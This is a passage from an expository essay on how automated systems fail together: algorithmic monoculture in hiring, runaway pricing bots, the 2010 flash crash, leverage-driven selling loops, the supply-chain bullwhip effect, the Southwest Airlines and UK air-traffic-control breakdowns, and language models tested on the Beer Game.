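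The misleading comments reached every trader, so they would probably have done similar damage in a market that mixed several models. Ross and colleagues divide the correlated responses into a part due to models being from the same family and a part due to shared surroundings, such as the news. Using models from different families reduces only the first part.

### When everyone uses the best algorithm

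Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows only one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even under normal conditions and when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

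In their model, two firms rank the same job candidates, then take turns in random order, each hiring the best remaining person on its list. Suppose there are three candidates, one of them excellent. Each firm's own manager ranks her first half the time, and otherwise second or third with equal probability. A vendor's algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, with the rest again split equally. If both firms use the algorithm, they have the same list, so one of them hires her whenever she is in its top two, which is 80% of the time. If both rely on their managers, the two rankings are independent, and one of the firms hires her 81.25% of the time.

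Yet each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival relies on a manager, the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 41% to 47.5%. If its rival uses the algorithm, the chance rises from 37.5% to 40%. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up slightly worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this outcome.

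The loss in this example is small, and Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on such losses in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg worked on the 2021 paper.) In hiring markets like this one, with any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by pursuing their own interests. The proof assumes, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings can violate this assumption without limit, the loss has no limit either. The assumption is reasonable in familiar conditions, but it can fail when conditions change and a rule that used to pick good borrowers starts picking bad ones.

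Critics also worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) suggested that shared data and models could have this effect. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings were unrelated. By contrast, *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but systematic exclusion was rare. The last two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

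Accuracy can also matter more than variety. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, where each firm filled one job, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models were more correlated than randomly chosen ones.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the charge that monoculture excludes people from jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one regardless of which algorithms the firms use, because a firm that misses its first choice moves down its list. They also find that monoculture has mixed effects on people's control over their own prospects. Some applicants lose the chance to try again elsewhere, but those with the means to send more applications lose an advantage.

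They accept the objection that several independent algorithms together contain more information than one alone, and that a good candidate whom one algorithm overlooks may get a chance with another. They reply that firms could combine the separate algorithms into one that everyone uses. In their hiring simulations, the combined algorithm selected better people than either separate algorithms or one ordinary shared algorithm. But they doubt that building it would always be practical.

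The defence against the charge of exclusion does not apply to brittle automation, because it depends on a limited number of jobs. When a firm rejects one applicant, it hires another. The number of failures has no similar limit, since one pump's failure does not keep another running, and a thousand pumps can fail on the same day.

When firms share a combined algorithm, they fail less often but all at the same time. Suppose ten firms forecast demand with independent, bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of 10%, and a firm fails if its forecast is off by more than 6%. Each firm fails about 55% of the time, but all ten fail together about 0.25% of the time. If they all switch to the average of their ten forecasts, the standard deviation drops to about 3.2% and each firm fails about 6% of the time, but whenever one fails, they all do. Each firm would prefer the average, but a country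 that depends on the ten firms might not, if losing all of them at once is much worse than losing several at a time.

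## Pricing and trading programs that react to one another

Errors add up when many programs make the same mistake at once, and an error can grow with every exchange if the programs also react to each other's output. Such programs form a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs return, directly or through other systems, as its inputs. Feedback loops form easily in markets because trading programs act on prices and their trades change those prices.

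### A textbook for $23 million

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) described a loop between just two programs. A researcher in his laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

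Eisen kept watching and worked out the rule behind each price. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook's copy starts the day at price *P*, profnath's moves to 0.9983*P*, and bordeebook's then moves to

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *P* ≈ 1.2684*P*

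From a starting price *P*, the price after *n* rounds is *P* × 1.2684<sup>*n*</sup>. It grows without limit because the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. A product below 1 would have driven the price toward zero, and a product of exactly 1 would have kept it steady. Because profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% would have made the price keep rising, and bordeebook's markup was 27%.

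At that rate the price doubles about every three days. By the end of the second day, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds bring it to about $23.7 million, where it peaked on 18 April. If the climb began at $134.97, the price bordeebook's copy later returned to, it took about 51 rounds, or seven weeks. After the first two weeks the book would still have cost less than $4,000, which is expensive for a textbook but not newsworthy.

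Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and that it planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so its price had to cover that purchase. It could hope to attract buyers despite the higher price because it had many good ratings. Neither program had a rule to catch an absurd price, and the prices kept rising until 19 April, when profnath's dropped to $106.23, apparently because someone had finally noticed.

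A shop assistant with the same two price lists would have stopped raising the price long before it reached $1 million. A program with a maximum price would have stopped too, and such a program is simple to write. The episode did no harm, because nobody had to buy a new copy and used ones still cost $35.54. In a financial market, however, somebody's savings can be traded at an absurd price.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

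On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in under five minutes, to 9–10% down on the day, then recovered most of the sudden loss within half an hour. No news explained either movement. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's main findings and adds an analysis of more than 15,000 trading accounts.

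The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the index or to protect themselves against a fall. One contract was worth $50 times the index, about $55,000 that afternoon. It trades only on an electronic exchange in Chicago.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Bad news from Europe had already made the market unusually volatile, and there were fewer offers to buy than normal. The company used a program set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

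The rule treats volume as a sign of how much the market can absorb, which is reasonable in calm conditions because many trades usually mean many buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and then the program sells faster even though there are no new buyers. Suppose each contract it sells leads to *m* trades. Every 100 contracts traded in one minute then lead to 9*m* contracts traded in the next. If *m* is 5, the loop eventually raises volume to about 1.8 times what it would otherwise have been. If *m* is 12, every 100 contracts lead to 108 in the next minute, so volume and selling keep growing, as the textbook's price did, until the program completes its order or trading stops.

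The same company had sold a similar number of contracts in one day before. The regulators found that it used human traders and several programs that took account of price and time on that occasion, and that the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took about twenty minutes.

At first there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. Others were investors who wanted the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares by buying E-minis in Chicago and selling the equivalent in New York, either as individual shares or as SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index.

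The steep part of the decline began at about 2:41. By then, high-frequency traders had accumulated a few thousand contracts, and they sold about 2,000 of them as the market fell. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 because they were mostly trading with one another. By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

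With so few buyers left, small sales moved the price a long way. Craig Donohue, then chief executive of CME Group, which owns the exchange, gave the details to a committee of the two regulators in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010). The index future fell 12.75 points, or 1.2%, in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts, about one in every 5,000 traded that day. The last 6 points of the fall took five thousandths of a second and came from stop orders for about 400 contracts. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, so a sale that lowers the price can trigger another.

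The exchange had software that detected such cascades, and the software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price was three quarters of a point above its low, and over the next three minutes it rose by more than 40 points. By 2:55 it had returned to its level before the crash.

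Many individual shares were still falling. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, had traded at about $40 but sold for one cent at 2:47:54, when the E-mini had been rising for more than two minutes. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture under its own rules at 2:46:10, but Donohue believed that sell orders then went to other exchanges, which had no such rule and fewer buyers.

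Many of the missing buyers were programs that had stopped. The regulators found that a number of trading firms had built their systems to pause after a large price movement so that staff could check what was happening. This precaution is sensible for one firm, but when many firms paused at once, the only offers left for some shares were placeholders at a cent or at $100,000, which traders post when they must quote a price but don't want to trade. Programs with no rule against absurd prices accepted them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

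### The dispute over causes

The regulators blamed the flash crash on a large automated order in an already fragile market. *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, a 2010 blog post, criticizes their report for offering many impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* points out that Waddell & Reed, the firm that placed the order, had placed similar ones for decades.

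CME Group (2010) defended both its customer and its market. The 75,000-contract order was 1.3% of the day's volume. It made up less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and more than half of it was executed while prices were rising.

A share of volume is a poor measure of pressure, though. Ten traders passing one contract around add ten trades to the volume, but someone still has to end up holding it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them during the four days they studied. Slower dealers who also bought and resold within the day never held more than 1,500. By 2:45 Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000, roughly six times what the two groups together were willing to hold. Longer-term investors or arbitrageurs had to take the rest, and the price had to fall far enough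 to attract them.

The exchange's point about the rising market is harder to answer. After the pause, the program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in roughly seven minutes, about twice as fast as before, yet the price rose. Heavy selling alone therefore cannot explain the crash, because it drove the price down only while buyers were scarce.

One explanation for the scarcity is that arbitrageurs stopped connecting the two markets. When they are active, a seller in Chicago can draw on buyers in New York without knowing it. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that this link broke down, which left the large seller dependent on buyers in Chicago alone and made the sale extremely costly. They describe their evidence as suggestive, but the explanation fits the fact that individual shares kept falling after futures had begun to recover.

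Another explanation concerns the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how traders' holdings changed with prices, second by second, over the three days before the crash, and tested whether the pattern was different on 6 May. High-frequency traders followed the same pattern on 6 May as on ordinary days, tending to sell in the same second as the price fell. The slower dealers normally bought when prices fell, which steadies a market, but their pattern changed during the crash.

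According to this result, the high-frequency traders did not panic, but they may still have done harm. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and his co-authors concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile by how they responded to the selling. The two findings are compatible, because a program that sells into small dips does little damage while others are ready to buy but can deepen a fall when they aren't. The data are also limited to completed trades, so they leave out the offers that traders withdrew.

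In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that he had placed many large sell orders at prices where they were unlikely to be executed, and that the false impression of heavy selling had contributed to the crash.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, checked this against the E-mini's order records, which are accurate to a thousandth of a second. In the hour before the crash, sell orders came to heavily outnumber buy orders, but only at prices far from the current one. On the days they sampled, imbalances that far away had almost no relationship with the price changes that followed. They concluded that Sarao probably did not cause the crash and could not have foreseen it. They could not rule out that some programs had reacted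 to his orders, because the programs' code is secret. Later in 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea did not establish what effect his orders had.

Their own explanation is close to the regulators'. In their simulation, a large sell order in a nervous market can produce a flash crash without any news, and the danger rises as fast traders who use up other people's offers become more numerous relative to slower investors. They also compared the day of the crash with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a similar path in the same hour of the afternoon on both days, but there was no crash in 2011, so a flood of messages in a nervous market is evidently not enough to cause one.

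Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that, as the crash began, reports of some trades in SPY started to reach the public record late, which nobody had explained. Traders who relied on these reports saw prices increasingly out of date. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the trades began to appear in the record marked as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The delay may have been only a symptom of hectic trading. But it may also have given firms a good reason to stop buying, in which case the five-second pause contributed less to the recovery than the exchange claimed.

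Most of these explanations are compatible. The selling program had a rule that suited a market with plenty of buyers, and it kept following the rule after the buyers had left. This alone probably would not have caused the crash on a calmer day, or if the other programs had kept buying.

A person would have done better at some points in the crash but not others. Someone selling by hand could have seen the price dropping and waited, and the company's earlier five-hour sale suggests its traders knew how to do this. Nobody could have stepped in during the final half second, whereas Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes two years later. Some shares sold for a cent, a price any person would have refused, but a simple program with a minimum price would have refused it too.

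### Funds that sell because they have lost money

Programs that hold the same assets can form a loop even if they don't monitor each other. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $700 million and buys $800 million of shares. It aims to keep its holdings at eight times its own money. If the shares fall by 1%, its holdings are worth $792 million and its own money shrinks to $92 million, which supports holdings of only $736 million. It therefore sells $56 million of shares, or 7% of its original holdings.

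In general, if a fund's holdings are *L* times its own money and prices fall by a small fraction *x*, the fund has to sell a fraction (*L* − 1)*x* of its holdings. One fund's sales may not matter, but if many funds own the same shares, they all sell together and lower the price again. If selling a fraction *f* of their holdings lowers the price by *kf*, each fall is *k*(*L* − 1) times the last one. This product corresponds to the 1.2684 in the textbook example. If it is 0.5, the falls get smaller and add up to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times the original fall. If the market can absorb only half as much selling, *k* doubles, the product reaches 1, and the selling continues until somebody else buys or the funds have nothing left to sell.

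Something like this probably happened in August 2007 to hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bet on some shares rising relative to others and tried not to depend on the market as a whole. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of this kind, which bought recent losers and bet against recent winners. Without borrowing, it lost almost 7% in the three days from 7 August and regained almost 6% on 10 August. The general market rose on the first two losing days.

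Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund had to sell its positions quickly, perhaps to meet losses on something unrelated, such as mortgages. Its sales hurt every fund with similar positions. Those funds then followed their rules for limiting losses and reduced their own holdings, which hurt the others further. The quick rebound supports this account, because prices that fall only as a result of forced sales should recover when the sales end. But Khandani and Lo inferred the sequence from prices and fund returns, without seeing the funds' trades, and presented it as a hypothesis.

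The funds' rules had presumably done well on past data, and each fund could measure its own risk, but none could easily find out how many others held the same shares. Selling after a loss is prudent if only one fund does it. Whether the rule is dangerous depends on what other funds own, which was not among its inputs. More adaptable software with the same inputs would have had the same problem, although its owners might have guessed that successful methods attract imitators.

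Cryptocurrency exchanges have automated this kind of selling more completely. Many let customers trade with borrowed money, and when a customer's deposit no longer covers the possible losses, the exchange's software closes the position without waiting for the customer to add money. On 10 October 2025, Donald Trump announced a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices dropped. Within 24 hours, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of customers' positions, according to the data company CoinGlass. The total doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the loop, because the tariff news would have caused some selling anyway.

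The same difficulty affects claims about AI in share trading. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, give two examples of programs reacting alike: the 12.4% fall of Japan's Nikkei index on one day in August 2024, after a modest change in interest rates, and the 67% jump in the shares of the American taxi company Lyft after a typing error. But the two studies they cite there appeared in 2014 and 2017, before either event. The Lyft case is also a weak example of poor adaptability, since a person who read the same typing error might well have bought the shares too.

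Their main contribution is a model that combines shared errors with feedback. They calculate a quantity, *r*, by multiplying the share of institutions that use AI, the correlation between the AI systems' signals, and the strength with which AI forecasts feed back into what they are forecasting, and dividing by the effect of trades on prices. Losses in a crisis are 1/(1 − *r*) times as large as they would be without feedback. When there is no feedback, *r* is zero, and shared errors make prices more erratic but nothing amplifies them. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, similar reactions even kept prices closer to true value as long as the information was sound.

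Meng and Chen used the quarterly holdings of 10,957 American investment managers between 2013 and 2024 to estimate that *r* lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. Among managers they classed as human-driven, the spread of returns was 41% wider in troubled times than in calm ones. It hardly changed among those they classed as AI-driven, as expected if their systems err together in all conditions.

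These estimates are tentative. Quarterly holdings cannot reveal a loop that lasts minutes or days. Meng and Chen inferred that about 70% of institutions use AI from the growing similarity of their holdings, which could have other causes, such as the popularity of index funds. The loop in their model also gets stronger when trades move prices less, because the effect of trades on prices is in the denominator. The events of 2010 look more like the example of the indebted funds, where the loop gets stronger when trades move prices more.

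### Panics among people

Human traders have also panicked without any help from machines. On two consecutive trading days in October 1929, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by almost 13% and then by almost 12%. Its largest one-day fall, 22.6%, came on 19 October 1987, when people still did most of the trading on the floor of the exchange. That fall was more than twice as deep as the 2010 flash crash at its lowest point.

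Formulas as well as human judgment drove the selling in the 1987 crash. Many pension funds had bought portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses by selling index futures as share prices fell. A formula set how much to sell, and it required more selling as prices fell. Together the funds had far more to sell than the market could take, and their sales lowered prices further. People placed many of the orders by telephone, but this kind of loop requires only that enough participants follow a rule to sell when prices fall, whether people or programs place the orders.

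Automation made the 2010 crash much faster than the 1987 crash. In 1987 the Dow took nearly an hour and a half, on average, to lose each 5% of its opening value. In 2010 the E-mini lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, about 25 times as fast. A fund manager in 1987 had time to telephone a colleague, learn that others were selling too and decide to stop, although many kept selling, but nobody could have done any of this in the worst seconds of the 2010 crash.

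The market also recovered much faster in 2010. The sudden losses were mostly gone within half an hour, while the Dow did not regain its August 1987 peak until August 1989. This comparison makes automated trading look somewhat better than it should, because share prices had risen steeply before the 1987 crash and part of that fall may have reflected a lasting change in investors' views of what companies were worth. The sudden drop in 2010 had no such basis, and investors could soon see that it made no sense.

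The record shows that trading programs can complete a whole crash before anyone understands it, and that they can all stop buying in the same second. It does not show that automated markets crash more deeply than human ones. A crash is also easier to undo than a missed delivery, because a price recovers as soon as somebody is willing to pay it, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades afterwards.

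## Supply chains and schedules run on fixed rules

Supply chains also have feedback loops, but these act through goods, which move more slowly than prices. A shop that orders too much may not notice for weeks, and by then its supplier has ordered more as well. This can happen even if the firms share no software and make no arithmetic mistakes.

### How an ordering rule magnifies demand

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) argued in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* that a company's orders to its suppliers can vary more than its own sales, and that the distortion tends to grow at each step away from the customer. This is called the bullwhip effect. Their management article, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, gives the example of Pampers nappies. Shop sales fluctuated only moderately, but executives at the manufacturer, Procter & Gamble, were surprised by how much distributors'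 orders varied.

Suppose a shop sells 100 packs a week and deliveries take two weeks. Its ordering program is set to keep two weeks of sales in stock or on order, based on average sales over the last five weeks. Each week it orders as many packs as the shop sold, plus any change in the target. If sales rise to 110, the average goes from 100 to 102 in the first week and the target from 200 to 204. The shop therefore orders 110 + 4 = 114 packs, so a 10% rise in sales causes a 14% rise in orders.

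The wholesaler follows the same rule but sees only the shop's orders, so it orders about 120. The distributor above it orders about 127 from the factory. After five weeks the shop's average has caught up with the single change in customer demand and its orders settle at 110, but orders to the factory drop to about 104, which is less than customers are buying.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, calculated how large the effect must be. Let *L* be the lead time, the number of periods between placing an order and receiving it, and *p* the number of past periods in the average. Under the shop's rule, each order equals (1 + *L*/*p*) times the latest sales, minus *L*/*p* times the sales of the period that has just dropped out of the average. If sales in different periods are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance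 of sales is

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

This is a lower bound, because firms that also adjust their safety stock to recent sales will vary their orders more. With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the bound is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. After three such firms in a row that don't share data on customer demand, the variance of orders is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5 times that of sales, so a typical swing is about three times as large. If all three firms base their forecasts on customers' purchases, their lead times add up to six weeks in a single formula and the bound falls to 6.28, so sharing data reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

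Averaging over 20 weeks lowers the bound for one firm further, to 1.22, but the program then takes 20 weeks to catch up with a lasting change in demand.

Real companies seem to amplify demand much less than the formula suggests. Bray and Mendelson studied 4,689 American companies between 1974 and 2008 and found that purchases varied more than sales at about two-thirds of them. The extra variability averaged 15.8% of demand variability, with a median of 6.7%, compared with 112% in the example above. The figures are quarterly, so they would smooth out many weekly swings.

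People can also produce the bullwhip effect without programs. Besides forecasting, Lee and colleagues blamed large batched orders, price promotions and rationing. When a supplier rations a scarce product by order size, customers have a reason to order more than they need and cancel later.

### Panic buying in 2020

Ordering by a moving average works particularly badly when a burst of buying soon ends. Suppose sales at the same shop triple to 300 packs for one week and then return to 100. The shop orders 380 packs that week, and its wholesaler orders 492. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the shop's average, so the shop orders only 20 packs and the wholesaler orders none.

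In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic caused such bursts in many countries at once. In May, *MIT Technology Review* reported that bulk orders had disrupted the automated stock system of a company supplying sauces to shops in India. The company needed outside help because its sales forecasts no longer matched what was selling. *Fortune* reported that Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, had a model for predicting whether products would be in stock, and that its accuracy had dropped from 93% to 61%. Instacart's engineers had to retrain the model on more recent data.

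The consultancy Pactera Edge told *MIT Technology Review* that automation was in a tailspin, but it had an interest in selling repairs. Other firms said their systems were just about working, with manual corrections when needed. These accounts come from individual companies, so they can't establish how common failures were or how much of this automation people had to repair by hand.

Using only recent data lets a forecast adapt sooner but can make ordering less stable. If the shop shortens its average from five weeks to two, the bound on amplification rises from 2.12 to 5.

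The customers emptying the shelves were reacting to the news. A buyer who had heard the same news would have guessed that families were stocking up and would soon buy less, but a program that received only sales figures could not detect this.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

In an airline's schedule, each flight needs an aircraft and a crew that an earlier flight has brought to the right airport. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports that Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights over Christmas 2022 and stranded over two million passengers. The department's *Consent Order* (2023) gives 16,900 as the number of flights cancelled or significantly delayed. The pilots' union counted 16,700 cancellations and put the cost to the airline at about $820 million.

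Southwest paid passengers more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements. The $140 million penalty was for its treatment of passengers, not its scheduling. In a second *Consent Order* (2025), the department waived the last $11 million because Southwest had invested $112.4 million in its operations control centre.

The fullest accounts of the scheduling failure come from two interested parties, Southwest's chief operating officer Andrew Watterson (2023) and its pilots' union president Casey Murray (2023). Both testified at the same Senate hearing in February 2023.

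The storm was worse than forecast. According to Watterson, Southwest cancelled almost all its flights in Denver from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December, and in Chicago from midday on 22 December to the end of 23 December. A quarter of its flight crews were based at these two airports. Crews generally worked three-day sequences of flights across the country, so when a crew could not leave Denver on the first day, flights in other cities had no crew on the second and third.

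Southwest used a program called SkySolver to reassign crews. The program kept running throughout, but it relied on up-to-date records of each crew's assignments, and flights were being cancelled at short notice faster than staff could update the records. Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports Watterson's explanation that the program was very good at planning changes ahead but could not catch up once it fell behind. Murray adds that a separate program rearranged aircraft and passengers largely without accounting for crews, so its plans could conflict with SkySolver's.

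Schedulers resorted to pencil and paper. Murray says the airline flew 517 aircraft empty to reposition them, and that between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers. On 26 December, managers decided to cancel two-thirds of flights for the next three days so staff could get crews and aircraft into position. The full schedule resumed on 30 December, nine days after the trouble began.

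Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, later blamed the weather, not the technology. Murray disagreed, pointing out that other airlines had used SkySolver in the same storm without trouble. He also described a similar breakdown in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost Southwest $75 million. The union had long campaigned for better scheduling software, but Watterson's testimony supports its main point, since he said the software needed a new function to handle a large backlog. The storm started the disruption, and the missing function probably made it last much longer.

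Neither a person nor a more adaptable program could have done better with SkySolver's outdated records, because both would have assigned crews who were in the wrong city. The schedulers had more information than the program and still could not keep up by hand. But individual crews knew where they were. Murray says Southwest sometimes cancelled a flight for lack of a crew when pilots who could have flown it were already booked on it as passengers. Getting the crews' locations into the system quickly would have helped more than better planning. Managers eventually made the decision that worked, and they could have made it sooner.

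### UK air traffic control, August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for British airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled, and puts the total cost at £75–100 million. Flight restrictions lasted seven hours, but some passengers did not get home until the end of the week.

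The valid flight plan was for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. To find the part of the route in British airspace, the program used an expanded version of the plan, to which a European system had added waypoints, the named positions that mark a route. The program rejected two possible exit points because they were not in the airline's original plan. It accepted the next one, DVL, which meant Deauville in France, because the original plan also contained a DVL. That DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code.

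According to this result, the flight would leave British airspace long before it entered. The program treated that as a sign of corrupt data and disconnected itself to avoid passing errors to air traffic controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protected them against a power cut or a broken machine. But they ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so the same unusual flight plan could make both fail. The operator, NATS, had included duplicate waypoint codes in its specification, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed the necessary logic in the code. Before that day the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans, none with this combination.

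Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 when the system was working. Controllers had four hours of stored data, but it was becoming outdated as flights changed course or speed. NATS therefore limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00.

Restarting the program did not help, because the system that delivered flight plans kept each one in its queue until it received confirmation that processing was complete. After every restart, it sent the same plan and the program stopped again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Staff did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure, and its engineers estimate that they then found a solution within 30 minutes.

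NATS defended designing the program to stop, saying the program could not tell whether one flight plan or many were faulty. The panel replied that the program should have been able to set the faulty plan aside. Stopping did keep airborne aircraft safe, and the panel learned of no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure.

NATS estimated that replacing the program with manual entry would require about 200 more staff during the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. It expected them to handle 80% of the normal load and make more errors. The panel agreed that this was not worthwhile. But by the panel's own estimate of the damage, one such failure costs as much as employing the extra staff for seven to nine years, so the financial case depends heavily on how often failures occur.

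A clerk reading the flight plan would probably have seen that an aircraft from Los Angeles passes North Dakota before Britain and Deauville after it. A baffled clerk would have put the plan aside and opened the next one. The program was less adaptable than a clerk, although a short piece of ordinary code would have prevented this failure. The engineers were free to improvise but still needed hours because they did not fully understand how the two systems were connected.

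### Language models that place orders

Researchers have begun to test whether language models could replace fixed ordering rules. Many use the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Its four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much to order. They pay for unsold stock and for late deliveries. They cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

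In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to copies of one language model. Customers ordered 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Each model played the 25-week game 30 times, and the researchers compared its costs with those of more than 100 students who played under the same conditions.

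Without any special preparation, Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77% below the students', and GPT-5 mini's were 33% lower. With spending limits and better information, the best setup cut costs by up to 80%. But the results varied greatly between identical games:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
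| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

Long and colleagues call the underlying problem agent bullwhip. When they repeated the game with the same customer demand, the models' orders differed from run to run, and the differences were larger closer to the factory and grew over time. An unusually large order early in the game changed everyone's stock, which led to more unusual orders.

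The differences remained even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week. With the right starting stock, the shop's moving-average rule would then order 4 units every week and cause no swings. The models were therefore less stable than this simple fixed rule when demand was constant.

Beating students is also easier than it sounds. In John Sterman's 1989 study of the Beer Game, human teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Long and colleagues did not compare language models with such a rule, so their results do not establish that the models should replace one.

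Asking the model for 10 or 100 answers and taking the most common one did not help, because the model tended to repeat the same mistakes, such as failing to account for goods already on order. A fixed budget, which prevented very large orders, cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25% and Llama 4 Maverick's by 41%. Telling every player what customers were currently buying also reduced costs, but adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it made the more advanced models do worse than they did with current demand alone.

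Extra training worked best. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games with random demand and rewarded orders that led to lower costs. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, its highest from 2,847 to 1,353, and its variation between games from 26% to 13%. Average demand in the training games was between about 5 and 20 units a week, so the test's step from 4 to 8 was not a severe change. The result is little evidence of how the trained model would handle a tenfold rise in demand.

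A model can also identify the right order but fail to place it. CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* describes experiments by Chen Zhi and colleagues with the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose how much stock to buy before knowing demand. The best order covers demand with probability *g*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is the profit on each item sold and *l* is the loss on each one left unsold. If a newspaper earns £3 when it sells and loses £1 when it doesn't, the seller should order enough to meet demand on 75% of days.

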